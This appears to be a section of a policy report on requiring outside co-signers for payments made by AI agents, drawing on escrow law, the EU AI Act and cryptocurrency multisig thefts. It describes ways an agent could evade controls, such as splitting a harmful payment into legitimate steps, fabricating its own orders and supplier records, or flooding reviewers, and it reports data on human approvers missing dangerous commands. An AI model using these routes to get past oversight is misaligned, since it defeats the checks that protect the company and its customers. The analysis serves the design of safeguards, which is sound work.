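An escrow agent that held $240,000 on average would need a $35,000 bond. Even the largest bond would cover only about a fifth of this one payment. The state relies much more on screening, audits and separate trust accounts, which work for escrow because the main danger is that the agent steals or loses the deposit. A co-signer never holds the deposit, so its typical failure would be a careless approval, which an audit of trust accounts wouldn't detect.

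A law on co-signers could more easily borrow the escrow rules on ownership, referrals and labelling. A California developer selling family homes may not require buyers to use an escrow company in which the developer owns or controls 5 percent or more, and buyers can't waive this rule. Escrow agents may not pay for referrals. An estate agent who handles escrow under a business name containing the word "escrow" has to add "a non-independent broker escrow".

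### Facts confirmed by outside sources

Escrow already includes a little outside checking. California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4104. Duties of Escrow Holder* (2025), has an optional item for property sales, under which the agent must obtain reliable evidence that a broker held a licence before it pays the broker's commission. Salfeld-Nebgen's model from June 2026 makes this kind of evidence the whole basis for the decision. One of the paper's examples is an AI agent that has finished a piece of software and wants to release it to users:

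1. The agent declares what it wants to do. A central service, the hub, gives the request a random identifier and lists the statements it needs.
2. The agent takes the identifier to the testing system, the code-review system and the security scanner. Each checks one thing and signs a statement that includes the identifier and an expiry time. In the example, the testing system reports that the tests passed and covered 94.2 percent of the code.
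3. The agent brings the statements to the hub, which checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, and whether anything is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed rule. The tests must have passed and covered at least 80 percent of the code, at least two reviewers must have approved it, no review comment can remain open, and the scan must show no serious vulnerabilities. Otherwise the answer is no.
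5. The hub releases the software itself or gives the agent a permission limited to that one action. It logs the decision with all the evidence.

Salfeld-Nebgen compares the agent to a courier, since it carries evidence it can't forge. The agent also has no credentials to release the software on its own. Because the rule is fixed, anyone with the log can rerun the decision and should get the same answer.

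For the $240,000 payment, the rule might call for four statements. The receiving bank confirms the name on the account, the supplier confirms that the account is its own, the purchasing system shows a matching order, and the warehouse confirms delivery. An outside co-signer would naturally run the hub, but only the bank and the supplier are outside the company's control. Statements from the company's own purchasing system and warehouse protect it against a hijacked agent, provided that the agent can't write to those systems, but not against a finance director who can have a false order entered.

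Each statement also has to identify what the source checked. In the paper's example, the signed test result contains the request's identifier but nothing that identifies the code. Unless the testing system looks up the request, an agent could have one version tested and release another. For a payment, a statement such as "account confirmed" would need to include the account number.

### True statements and bad payments

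The hub can verify only that the bank signed a statement, not that the statement is true. Salfeld-Nebgen calls the integrity of the sources a foundational assumption. Someone who broke into the supplier's systems could defeat the payment rule by confirming the fraudulent account with the supplier's own key. A second source helps only if the same break-in wouldn't compromise both.

A true statement can also become false within hours. The supplier might confirm the account, then discover that the confirmation came from an employee who was in on the fraud. The expiry time limits this risk but doesn't remove it. For facts that can change suddenly, the paper recommends a short expiry time or another check immediately before the action. A computer can easily repeat a query to a bank, but somebody has to spend time telephoning the supplier again.

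Split actions are harder to handle. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that an agent can break a harmful goal into steps that are each legitimate, and compares this to a doctor who writes a valid prescription for an improper purpose. The bank can catch an invoice split into three transfers of $80,000 by adding up payments to the same recipient, but the agent may spread the money over several recipients.

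An agent can also divide the job by function. For example, it could register a new supplier on Monday, raise an order for consulting work on Wednesday, record the work as done a week later, and then ask to pay. The purchasing system would correctly confirm that there is an order and a record that the work was completed, because the agent created both.

The paper's remedy is human review of new or unusual patterns. Its design allows another partial remedy, because each completed action produces a signed receipt that a later rule can require. In the paper's medical example, the hub won't authorise a prescription for a transferred patient until it has a receipt for the release of the patient's records. A payment rule could instead use receipts to trigger review, sending the payment to a person if the same agent had created the supplier's record in the past 30 days. This would catch the consulting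 example but miss an agent that waited 31 days, or two agents that divided the work.

### Judgement and the company's secrets

A co-signer that exercises judgement assesses whether the company should make this payment at all. It can detect that the consulting fee is three times the usual rate, even if no fixed rule covers this. It needs much more information about the company's business to do so.

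| Question | What the co-signer needs | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Does the account belong to the supplier? | Earlier invoices, messages about the change of account, a telephone number on file | The supplier's identity and payment history |
| Did anyone order this? | The purchase order and the contract | Prices and terms |
| Has someone tampered with the agent? | Its instructions, the attachments it read and a log of its steps | How the company runs its agent, and whatever else those files contain |
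| Is it a bribe? | The supplier's owners, the work it did, comparable prices, and who introduced it | Business relationships, personal data and perhaps legal advice |

The co-signer needs the least material to answer the account question, and most companies could probably accept sharing it. It needs the most to answer the bribery question, and a company that is paying a bribe has a strong reason to withhold revealing documents or send misleading ones. The co-signer would therefore need a right to ask for more material and a duty to refuse to sign if the company doesn't provide it.

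Confidentiality rules would make companies more willing to share information with a co-signer. California escrow agents may not give information about an escrow to third parties without the clients' approval. A co-signer that made the same promise could refuse to approve a bribe but could not warn anyone about it unless the law required it to, so the company could try to pay the bribe another way. A co-signer that works for competing firms would also learn what each of them pays its suppliers, and a promise of secrecy may not reassure those firms.

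Judgement also revives the problem in the *Lee* case, because the co-signer has to decide whether to believe what it sees. Parsons Behle advises an escrow agent who suspects fraud to withdraw, under a contract that allows withdrawal for any reason and without explanation. When a payment can't proceed without the co-signer, withdrawing amounts to a veto. A right to refuse without giving reasons would protect the co-signer from being sued over an accusation, but the company couldn't tell a careful refusal from a lazy one. As a reasonable compromise, the co-signer could tell the company in confidence which fact worried it.

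### Which actions need a signature

Salfeld-Nebgen leaves it to each organisation to decide which actions are risky enough to control. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, a conceptual book by an IBM engineer, proposes thresholds based on risk level and amount for sending decisions to a person, but leaves their calibration to future work. There is no tested set of numbers to copy. Four properties of an action matter most:

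- **Irreversibility.** A bank transfer to a criminal is often impossible to recover, while a mistaken draft order costs nothing to delete.
- **Size.** This is the easiest property to measure and the easiest to evade by splitting.
- **Effect on outsiders.** The company has little reason to protect people who don't share its losses.
- **Novelty.** A first payment to an account has no history that would make an error stand out.

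For the company's own losses, a rough calculation combines most of these. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *L* the loss the company couldn't recover, *d* the chance that the co-signer would catch the problem, and *c* the cost of the review, including delay. The signature is worth having if *p × L × d* is greater than *c*. Suppose, using invented rates, that one in 500 payments to new accounts is fraudulent and the co-signer catches half of them. Reviewing an unrecoverable $240,000 payment is then worth up to $240. If the fraud rate for a familiar account is one in 50,000, the same review is worth up to $2.40, the same reduction as if the payment were a hundred times smaller.

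So a rule based only on the amount will select the wrong payments for review. It would flag a large monthly payment to a long-standing landlord but miss a change to a supplier's bank details, which moves no money and determines where all later payments go. If every new or changed account needs a signature before its first payment, splitting a $240,000 transfer to the fraudster into three of $80,000 doesn't avoid that requirement.

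The calculation doesn't work for a bribe, because the company may expect to gain from paying it. *L* is then negative from the company's point of view, and no review is worth paying for, so someone other than the company has to put such payments on the list.

### One payment, a budget or a whole task

The co-signer could approve each payment, a budget for many payments, or a task such as "settle the March invoices". Goujon's design allows the first two, because every action must carry either its own approval or a "capability envelope", permission to act within set bounds.

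Approving a budget saves work, and it can be as exact as approving a single payment if the co-signer signs the limits. For example, the co-signer could approve up to $300,000 this week to twelve listed accounts, with at most $40,000 to each. The bank must then keep a running total, because no single payment order shows how much of the budget is left. The $240,000 payment would fall outside this budget because it is too large and goes to an unlisted account.

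A co-signer that approves the task sees its purpose most clearly, so it is more likely to notice when several harmless steps add up to something harmful. But the agent chooses the accounts and amounts after the co-signer has signed. This makes task approval much like an escrow instruction with a blank to be filled in later, which California prohibits. Task approval can still be useful as a first step, followed by a separate signature for any step that involves a new account or can't be undone. The co-signer then knows the task's purpose when it reviews that step.

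### A two-person rule in European law

The EU's AI Act has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd from camera footage. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the text of the Act's provision on human oversight, the organisation using the system can't act or make a decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover supplier payments. For law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, it doesn't apply where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

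The rule does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets 2 December 2027 as the starting date for this group of high-risk systems. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Both people may work for the same deployer. *Recital 73* of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, allows them to come from one or more entities and to include the person operating the system. The rule therefore requires a double check but doesn't give an outsider a veto. The action it covers still fits the criteria above, because the person harmed by a false match is usually outside the organisation that runs the cameras.

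Payment rules could usefully copy the word "separately". If two people look at the same forged invoice, the second check adds little. It would be better for one to phone the supplier and the other to check the account name with the bank.

The recital also suggests that an automatic log of the two verifications could be enough. Such a log would show two confirmations even if neither person had looked at the image. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe regulators as choosing between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments with real overseers, which take a lot of resources. An experiment on a payment co-signer could be fairly simple. The company and the bank could mix invoices with altered account numbers in with ordinary ones, block those payments in advance, and count how many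 the co-signer approves.

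## What shared-key custody has and has not prevented

Cryptocurrency custody is the closest existing case of an outside party co-signing transactions that machines carry out. For about a decade, some owners have let an outside firm hold one of the keys to their money, so that a thief who steals the owner's key still can't spend the money. This has worked fairly well against stolen keys but poorly against deception. In several of the largest thefts, the thief got authorized people to sign.

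### How a shared wallet works

A cryptocurrency wallet consists of private keys that control coins on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Those computers carry out any transaction with valid signatures, usually within minutes, and no bank can reverse it. If a wallet has only one key, anyone who copies that key can take all of its coins.

A multisignature wallet, or multisig, applies a k-of-n rule. In a 2-of-3 wallet, a transaction needs signatures from any two of the three keys. The blockchain rejects a transaction with too few signatures, so the executor itself enforces the rule.

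An outside firm that holds one of three keys doesn't necessarily have a veto. Unchained (2026), a company that sells shared custody, normally leaves two keys with the client and keeps the third as a backup. A payment needs two keys, so the client can pay without Unchained, which can't pay alone. This helps a client who loses a key but doesn't restrain the client. The client can lock one of its keys in a safe so that ordinary payments need Unchained's signature, but that restriction lasts only until someone opens the safe.

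The firm has a real veto in a 2-of-2 wallet. But if either side loses its key, the money is gone for good. Owners therefore add other controls:

- **A recovery key** lets the owner get the money back if a signer disappears. It is also a way around that signer's veto.
- **A spending limit** caps what can leave the wallet in a day. Either the co-signing firm's software or a program on the blockchain can enforce it.
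- **A time delay** holds an approved transaction for some hours or days, so that someone can cancel it.

Each of these has its own settings, and someone has the power to change them.

### Two outside firms that signed for a thief

Bitfinex, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept customers' bitcoin in 2-of-3 wallets, with the security company BitGo as the outside signer. According to CoinDesk's *What the Bitfinex Hack Means for Bitcoin Multi-Sig Security*, customers who borrowed or lent for margin trading held one key, and Bitfinex and BitGo held one each. For other traders, Bitfinex held two keys and BitGo held one. About a year before the theft, Bitfinex's finance chief, Giancarlo Devasini, wrote that it was now "impossible" for users to lose their bitcoin through a hack of Bitfinex.

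In August 2016, a thief took more than 119,000 bitcoin, then worth $71 million, from Bitfinex in just over three hours. The most detailed explanation comes from a confidential report by the consultancy Ledger Labs, commissioned by one of Bitfinex's owners. OCCRP's *Confidential Report Flags Bitfinex Security Lapses in Huge 2016 Hack* (2023) describes a version obtained by investigative journalists. Ledger Labs found that important operations required two of three security credentials, and that Bitfinex had put two of them on the same device. The thief got hold of two credentials and raised the daily limit in less than a minute. It is unclear whether the thief broke into that device. Ledger Labs also found that Bitfinex had no list restricting withdrawals to approved addresses and had not implemented controls that BitGo had proposed.

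Bitfinex disputes this. It told OCCRP that the analysis was "incomplete" and "incorrect", and that there was evidence of negligence by other parties. It did not deny that the report was authentic, but OCCRP could not independently confirm the findings. In 2016, BitGo's chief executive said its software had "functioned correctly", and both companies said BitGo was not at fault.

BitGo's statement could be true even if the leaked report is right. If co-signing software is designed to sign everything below a limit that the client can raise, it functions correctly even when it approves a theft. BitGo could have stopped much of the theft by waiting a day before accepting a higher limit, or by telephoning someone at Bitfinex who could not change the limit alone. Bitfinex's customers bore the loss at first, because the exchange cut every balance by about 36 percent and issued tokens that it later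 redeemed.

WazirX, an Indian exchange, lost about $230 million on 18 July 2024 from a 4-of-6 wallet. Its own staff held five keys, and Liminal, a custody company, held the sixth. Liminal's *Update on WazirX Incident* gives this sequence:

1. A WazirX employee tried to send an ordinary payment. The signed data that came back from the employee's computer didn't match the payment that Liminal had prepared, so Liminal's system rejected it.
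2. The same thing happened to a second employee. The thief now had two signatures on a malicious transaction, even though Liminal had refused both payments.
3. A third employee tried to approve a different payment and unknowingly signed the malicious transaction instead.
4. The thief submitted the malicious transaction with all three signatures. Liminal's key added the fourth.

That transaction gave the thief control of the wallet, and the withdrawals that followed did not go through Liminal at all.

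Liminal explains that its key signs once the required signatures arrive from the client, so the fourth signature only repeated the three employees' decision. Liminal did check transactions against a policy, but the thief had made the fields it checked in this one look legitimate. Its check on the other signatures also seems to have been weak. By Liminal's account, its key signed the employees' payment in step 3 even though the third employee's signature was not valid for it, and the blockchain then rejected the payment.

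Under the 4-of-6 rule, four WazirX employees could have approved a payment without Liminal, so Liminal never had a veto. Its automatic signature made the theft easier than if the wallet had required four employees to sign and had no outside signer, because the thief had to deceive only three employees.

Liminal also had a warning that most co-signers never get, because two computers had returned signatures for something other than the payment on the screen. Liminal displayed an error message each time and kept its key in service. A co-signer that sees such a mismatch should suspend its key and telephone the client.

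According to CoinDesk's *WazirX, Liminal Custody Blame Each Other*, WazirX blames Liminal and attributes the theft to a mismatch between what Liminal's interface displayed and what the transaction contained. The Indian news site Inc42 reported that each company then hired investigators. WazirX said that Mandiant, a Google subsidiary, had found WazirX's laptops clean and that the findings pointed to Liminal. Liminal said that the audit firm Grant Thornton had found no evidence of a compromise in Liminal's systems. Meanwhile, WazirX's parent company asked a Singapore court for protection from creditors, and customers could not get their money.

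Neither version reflects well on Liminal as a co-signer. If WazirX is right, Liminal supplied both the screen that the employees relied on and the fourth signature, so a single break-in could deceive every signer. If Liminal is right, its systems were not compromised and it could have read the transaction independently, but it still signed.

### Two thefts with no outside signer

Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, lost about $1.5 billion on 21 February 2025 from a wallet that needed at least three signatures. Its signers used web software from Safe, whose shared accounts can also require a human signature alongside an AI agent's. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains how the attackers broke into a Safe developer's computer and altered that software. The altered software worked normally for other users. When Bybit's signers opened a transfer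 between two of Bybit's own wallets, the page displayed that transfer but sent a different transaction to their signing devices. After each signature, the page restored the genuine details, so the next signer noticed nothing.

The transaction they signed replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one belonging to the attackers. A signing device with its own screen can expose such deception, but Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what the screens would have shown and found long strings of characters that were easy to mistake for the genuine ones. Bybit had also approved a similar-looking transaction that January. An investigator at the analysis firm Chainalysis said in *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device.

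Adding more signers would not have helped if they had all used the same page. Calculations of the error rate for several reviewers assume that they can fail independently, and Bybit's signers could not. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) identifies the lack of independent verification before approval as one of the main weaknesses. Bybit's AI system for detecting suspicious withdrawals did not stop this one. A transaction with all the right signatures can look normal to a program that checks for unusual behaviour.

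Within days, Bybit borrowed and bought enough of the currency to cover its customers' balances. A commentator in Communications of the ACM expected many customers to have significant losses.

Drift is a trading platform on Solana, a public blockchain. Any two of the five members of its Security Council could exercise administrative control. On 1 April 2026, thieves used two members' signatures to make themselves the administrator and took about $285 million.

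The council members had signed in advance. A Solana transaction normally expires about 90 seconds after signing, but an optional feature, useful for people who sign on offline devices, keeps it valid indefinitely. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs the timetable from the public ledger and Drift's statements. By 23 March, the thieves appear to have had the two signatures they needed. On 27 March, Drift replaced its council because a member had changed, which made those signatures useless. By 30 March, the thieves had two signatures valid for the new council. BlockSec suggests the changeover may have helped them, because signers expect unusual administrative requests at such a time.

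According to the security firm Range, the changeover also removed a safeguard, the delay that Drift's earlier arrangement had imposed before changes took effect. Once in control, the thieves raised the withdrawal limits on several markets and made 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes.

Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a law firm's note, describes how people posing as a trading firm began meeting Drift's staff in the autumn of 2025, months before the theft. They attended conferences and working sessions, helped fix small problems, and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. An outside co-signer would have had the advantage of never having met them, although patient thieves could befriend its staff too. Drift suspended withdrawals after the theft (Garcia, 2026, *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*), so its depositors were the first to suffer.

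### The same approval could change the rules

| | Bitfinex, 2016 | WazirX, 2024 | Bybit, 2025 | Drift, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent signer | BitGo, one key of three | Liminal, one key of six | None; Safe supplied the software | None |
| What signers saw | BitGo's software received requests within a raised limit, by the leaked account | Ordinary payments | A routine transfer | Misleading requests |
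| Who could change the rules | Anyone with two of Bitfinex's three credentials, by the leaked account | Any four of the six keyholders | Any three signers | Any two of the five members |
| Delay before execution | None reported | None reported | None reported | None after 27 March |
| Who bore the loss | Customers, at first | Customers | Bybit | Depositors, at first |

In all four cases, the approval needed to move money was also enough to change the protections around it. The Bitfinex thief raised a limit. At WazirX, Bybit and Drift, the decisive signatures gave the thieves control rather than authorising a payment, and the thieves then made the payments themselves.

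For the company with the $240,000 invoice, the equivalent would be a request to raise the $100,000 threshold, replace the co-signer's key or change a supplier's bank details. These requests should need more signers than a payment, in addition to any notice period.

The largest theft on record, at the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, did not depend on deceiving people. Exchanges keep some of their money in wallets from which software pays customers automatically. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) reports that Binance's own systems signed every transaction the attacker wrote, and that most of the $6.3 billion left in about twenty minutes. At the end of October, Binance's investigation was still at an early stage, and the company said it had found no evidence of leaked wallet keys.

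This case most resembles that of an AI agent with payment credentials. The attacker needed only to control a program that was allowed to request signatures, not to have the key itself. Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026), in *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise*, point out that splitting the key among several signers doesn't solve this problem if they all trust the same compromised service. An outside co-signer whose software signs whatever the company's payment system requests would have the same weakness.

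### Defences against a false display

In a presentation attack on the $240,000 payment, the co-signer's screen might show the account the real supplier has used for years, while the order awaiting a signature names the fraudster's account. The co-signer could call the supplier, confirm the account shown on the screen, and still send the money to the fraudster.

Syed and colleagues propose that each independent signer decode the exact bytes it is about to sign and compare the result with a separate record of what the customer confirmed. If the software can't interpret part of the transaction, it must hold the payment. WazirX's wallet lacked this protection, so the policy check could pass while the key signed something harmful.

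Plain-language explanations help people recognize risky signing requests. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, surveyed 50 cryptocurrency users and found that 64 percent mainly trusted familiar interfaces or brands, while 32 percent relied on data they could verify. They then showed 30 people simulated signing requests. Forty percent would have signed a phishing request, and about 43 percent would have signed for a suspicious program, the same share as for a regular spending request. In a final experiment with 128 people, participants who saw a plain-language explanation identified risky requests more accurately and with less effort than those using an ordinary wallet. All participants were wallet users viewing simulated screens, so professional signers with real money at stake may do better.

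A bank payment is much easier to display than a blockchain transaction, which can contain instructions inside other instructions. Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit might have avoided the theft with a simpler wallet that could only make transfers, because its devices could then have shown every request in readable form. The payment order is already this simple, since an amount, a currency and an account number fit on any screen. To keep it simple, the company should not let the same signed document also carry changes to settings.

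Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* recommends that signers recompute the transaction's hash on a separate, secured computer and compare it with the hash on the signing device. Trail of Bits sells security reviews, and it acknowledges that it inferred some of its findings about Bybit from outside the company. But the recommendation addresses the actual failure, because the attackers had altered only one source of information.

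Two devices from different manufacturers are still a single source if both load the payment from the company's own server. The co-signer could instead ask the bank for the order as the bank received it. An attacker would then have to alter the bank's copy as well.

A spending limit still works when every signer has been fooled, provided the signers can't raise it. In the design by Syed and colleagues, the signers check a customer's instruction and a separate budget, and each transaction must use up part of the budget before anyone signs. In tests on made-up records, a simplified version rejected all 1,200 bad requests and accepted all 3,000 good ones. In 20 trials with 64 simultaneous requests each, spending never exceeded the budget of 100 units. When the researchers compromised the source of customer instructions, malicious requests got through, but the budget still capped the loss. The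 simplified version did not decode real transactions, which is the hardest part of the design and matters most against a false display.

A limit that resets also allows losses to build up. With a cap of $50,000 a day on payments to new accounts, the company could lose $50,000 to a fraud it discovers the same day, and $250,000 to one it discovers after five days.

Crowell & Moring recommend delaying the execution of major actions by 24, 48 or 72 hours. To work at Drift, the delay would have had to start when the blockchain received the approvals. By 1 April the thieves had held the new council's signatures for about two days, so a 48-hour delay counted from signing would have been nearly over.

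A delay therefore works best when the approval expires quickly, such as after the 15 minutes in Schrock's example. The bank would then hold the $240,000 for a day after accepting the approval. It should also tell the company and the co-signer where the money is going, through a channel the agent doesn't control. If nobody reads the notice, the delay only makes the supplier wait longer.

These defences make sure that the money goes to the account the co-signer investigates, but none of them shows whether that account belongs to the supplier.

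### Products sold after the thefts

Several companies now sell automated co-signers. The security company Blockaid promotes one, called Cosigner, in *$285M Gone*, its article about the Drift theft. Cosigner simulates a transaction, checks the result against the client's rules, and signs or refuses in less than 300 milliseconds. Blockaid argues that Cosigner would have refused to sign the transaction that gave an unknown administrator control of Drift.

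That is plausible, because such a rule is simple to write and the software reads the transaction itself instead of a web page. But Blockaid chose its example rules after the theft, when it knew exactly what to forbid. Drift would also have had to require Cosigner's signature in addition to those of two council members. Blockaid says Drift had accepted a low quorum and no delay to act quickly, and a team with those priorities might also have chosen loose rules for Cosigner. The product also has an override, so attackers could next try to deceive the people who control it.

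Blockaid describes Cosigner as incorruptible by social engineering, but even if the software can't be manipulated this way, the people who write its rules can be. A fair test would give an outside team a wallet on which an ordinary client had set up Cosigner, and let the team try to get a harmful transaction signed.

### Why the thefts give no failure rate

The four thefts are well known because they succeeded. A co-signer that refuses a bad transaction usually has no reason to publicize the refusal, and its client may not want it to. These cases can therefore show how shared custody fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

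Totals for the industry have the same limitation. CoinMarketCap's *Crypto Lost $17B to Private Key Attacks Over 10 Years, DefiLlama Reports* counts 518 incidents and more than $17 billion in losses. Phishing attacks on multisignature wallets made up 10 percent of the total. CryptoNewz (2025) reported that the largest theft in each of three consecutive quarters involved a multisignature wallet. But owners tend to keep their largest holdings in multisignature wallets, so the largest thefts will often involve these wallets even if they are safer.

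Suppose thieves rob five of 1,000 large multisignature wallets and five of 100 large single-key wallets in a year. The number of thefts is the same, but a single-key wallet is ten times as likely to be robbed. To judge outside co-signers, someone would need to count all the wallets, record how much each held, and separate those that required an outsider's signature. No such comparison seems to be public.

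The four cases also provide little evidence about co-signers that exercise judgement, because none of them had one. Bybit and Drift had no outside signer. BitGo and Liminal were outside firms, but both appear to have signed automatically within rules that their clients could satisfy or change. Their record is a reason to doubt automatic outside signatures, but it doesn't show how well a reviewer who read the transaction, telephoned the client and could refuse would have done.

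### A flaw that separate keys survived

An accident in July 2026 provides better evidence that shared-key custody has prevented thefts. Coinkite, which makes the Coldcard signing device, announced that a programming mistake had made many of its devices generate predictable keys since 2021. According to Casa's *The Coldcard Vulnerability, Explained*, keys from the worst-affected models had about 40 bits of randomness instead of 128. That leaves roughly a trillion possibilities, which ordinary computers can search in hours, so thieves could work out a key without touching the device.

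Fortune (2026) reported that thieves took about 1,816 bitcoin, worth nearly $116 million, from more than 5,200 addresses. Single-key wallets were the most exposed. Unchained says that most multisignature wallets, including those of its own clients, were not immediately vulnerable. Nunchuk, which also holds one of each client's keys, reports in *Navigating an Emergency* (2026) that no subscriber lost any bitcoin. Casa, Unchained and Nunchuk all sell shared custody, so they had good reason to present the episode this way. Still, the episode is a natural comparison that the industry rarely gets, since the same flaw affected both single-key and multisignature wallets.

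The comparison reflects more than the extra keys, though. People who set up several keys are probably more careful in other ways. Nunchuk also sent its clients urgent warnings, and 99 percent of the funds it considered potentially vulnerable moved to safe addresses within 48 hours, so the warnings deserve some of the credit.

The outside firm's key did not always work as a veto either. If a client held two keys in a 2-of-3 wallet and both came from Coldcards, a thief who worked them out could produce enough signatures without the firm. The money was often still safe because, as Unchained explains, spending from a multisignature address also requires the public key for the third private key, which usually stays hidden until the owner first spends from the address. Requiring the firm's signature would have protected the money much more reliably.

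Casa compares key custody to aircraft, where separate teams build the backup flight computers so that one design mistake can't disable them all. Three keys from one manufacturer can likewise all have the same flaw. For the $240,000 payment, the co-signer should therefore generate its key on different equipment from the company's and run different approval software. An intruder who steals the agent's credentials would then still need the co-signer's key.

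The Coldcard episode supports this use of an outsider, which requires no judgement from anyone, but it provides no evidence that an outsider would recognise a false invoice. Co-signers could supply that evidence by publishing how many requests they received, how many they refused and why, and which approvals later turned out to be thefts. The outcomes would matter more than the number of refusals, since Liminal could have reported two correct refusals on the day WazirX lost $230 million.

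## Whether the co-signer can keep up: speed, errors and attention

Co-signers don't yet publish how many bad requests they catch, so this example uses invented numbers to show what the job involves. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. A reviewer spends three minutes on each action, catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest. The company can send everything to the reviewer, or only the 200 actions that look riskiest, which contain 8 of the 10 harmful ones.

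| | Review all 10,000 | Review the riskiest 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 9 | 7.2 |
| Harmful actions let through | 1 | 2.8 |
| Good actions wrongly refused | About 100 | About 2 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 8% | 79% |
| Reviewing time | 500 hours | 10 hours |

Reviewing every action would occupy more than 60 people working eight-hour days. It would also produce about eleven wrong refusals for every correct one, because good actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. A company that gets so many wrong refusals will soon ignore them or ask for an override. Compared with reviewing only the shorter list, reviewing everything takes 490 more hours and catches only 1.8 more harmful actions. That is about 270 hours for each additional harmful action caught, compared with less than an hour and a half for each one caught on the shorter list.

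With the shorter list, two of the ten harmful actions never reach the reviewer, so even a perfect reviewer would catch only eight. Catching more would require a better way of choosing the 200 actions on the list.

Daily totals also don't show whether reviewers can keep up at busy times. Two reviewers could handle 200 actions a day but only ten in 15 minutes. If twelve requests arrive together at the end of the month and each expires 15 minutes after issue, as in Schrock's example, two will lapse. An attacker could flood the reviewers with harmless requests to cause such lapses, or in the hope that the reviewers will start to hurry.

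Three minutes is also too short for the $240,000 payment, because someone has to phone the supplier. If ten of the 200 actions need half an hour each, the day's work rises from 10 hours to 14.5, and all ten requests expire before the reviewer has finished. Two time limits would work better, perhaps a working day for the co-signer to answer and then 15 minutes for the bank to act on the approval.

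### Whether people can monitor agents at all

Kolt's doubts about monitoring come from agency theory, the part of economics that studies one party acting on behalf of another. The agent usually knows more about the work than the person who delegated it, and monitoring is a standard remedy. Kolt argues that AI agents are hard to monitor because of their speed and scale, and because they make decisions that people can't interpret. In one of Kolt's examples, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform, and it is unclear when or how often the agent should ask for the user's consent.

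The 500 hours of work come from speed and scale, and reviewing fewer actions reduces them. Uninterpretable decisions are a bigger problem for someone who watches the agent and tries to work out what it is doing than for a co-signer. A co-signer can ask the supplier whether the account belongs to it, and the answer doesn't depend on why the agent proposed the payment. Kolt's objection is stronger when the co-signer suspects a bribe, because the payment's purpose then matters.

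Financial regulators have reached a similar view about speed. In June, the Financial Stability Board (2026), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, published 12 "sound practices" for AI as a consultation, not intended as an international standard. The Board says real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions becomes impractical as the use of agents grows. An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps, any of which could contain a mistake, so effective monitoring may need another AI system.

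The consultation suggests that financial institutions require human approval or dual authorisation for payments above a certain value and restrict agents' direct access to payment systems. It also warns against assuming that oversight works because a person is involved. Institutions should check whether their overseers are effective, reward them for the quality of their decisions, and investigate anyone who approves every recommendation unchanged. The institution remains accountable even if software does most of the monitoring.

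The final guidance came out on 15 October. It calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and for clear, risk-based triggers for human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). It also drops a suggestion that institutions treat agents as "synthetic employees". A risk-based trigger could cover every first payment to a new account, including the one for $240,000. But both versions are addressed to financial institutions, and two employees of the same institution could satisfy a dual-authorisation requirement.

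### What people approve when software keeps asking

The best recent figures on human approval of agents' actions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

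A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. In the invented case, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of the actions. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment, for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

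Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once a tester had seen 50 or more requests.

If those rates applied to the invented case, a person who reviewed all 10,000 actions would catch one or two of the ten harmful ones, or perhaps none. The reviewer with the shorter list would still catch seven if the lighter load preserved the 90% rate, so reviewing more actions can mean catching fewer harmful ones.

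Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic reviewer as the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were working on someone else's code in a test environment and had little to lose. The requests also interrupted their main task, which was writing software. Someone whose whole job is to check payments to new accounts might do much better.

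Another of Anthropic's figures gives that idea some support. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently do push back when a request is less frequent and describes something they care about. However, some of those rejections must reflect a preference for a different approach, and these don't show whether the users would have noticed a danger.

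People also find ways to avoid being asked. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A company can't skip approval this way if its bank refuses unsigned payments, but it can press for a higher threshold or a longer list of exempt suppliers, and it will have good reason to if most requests are a waste of time.

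### How to tell whether a reviewer is reading

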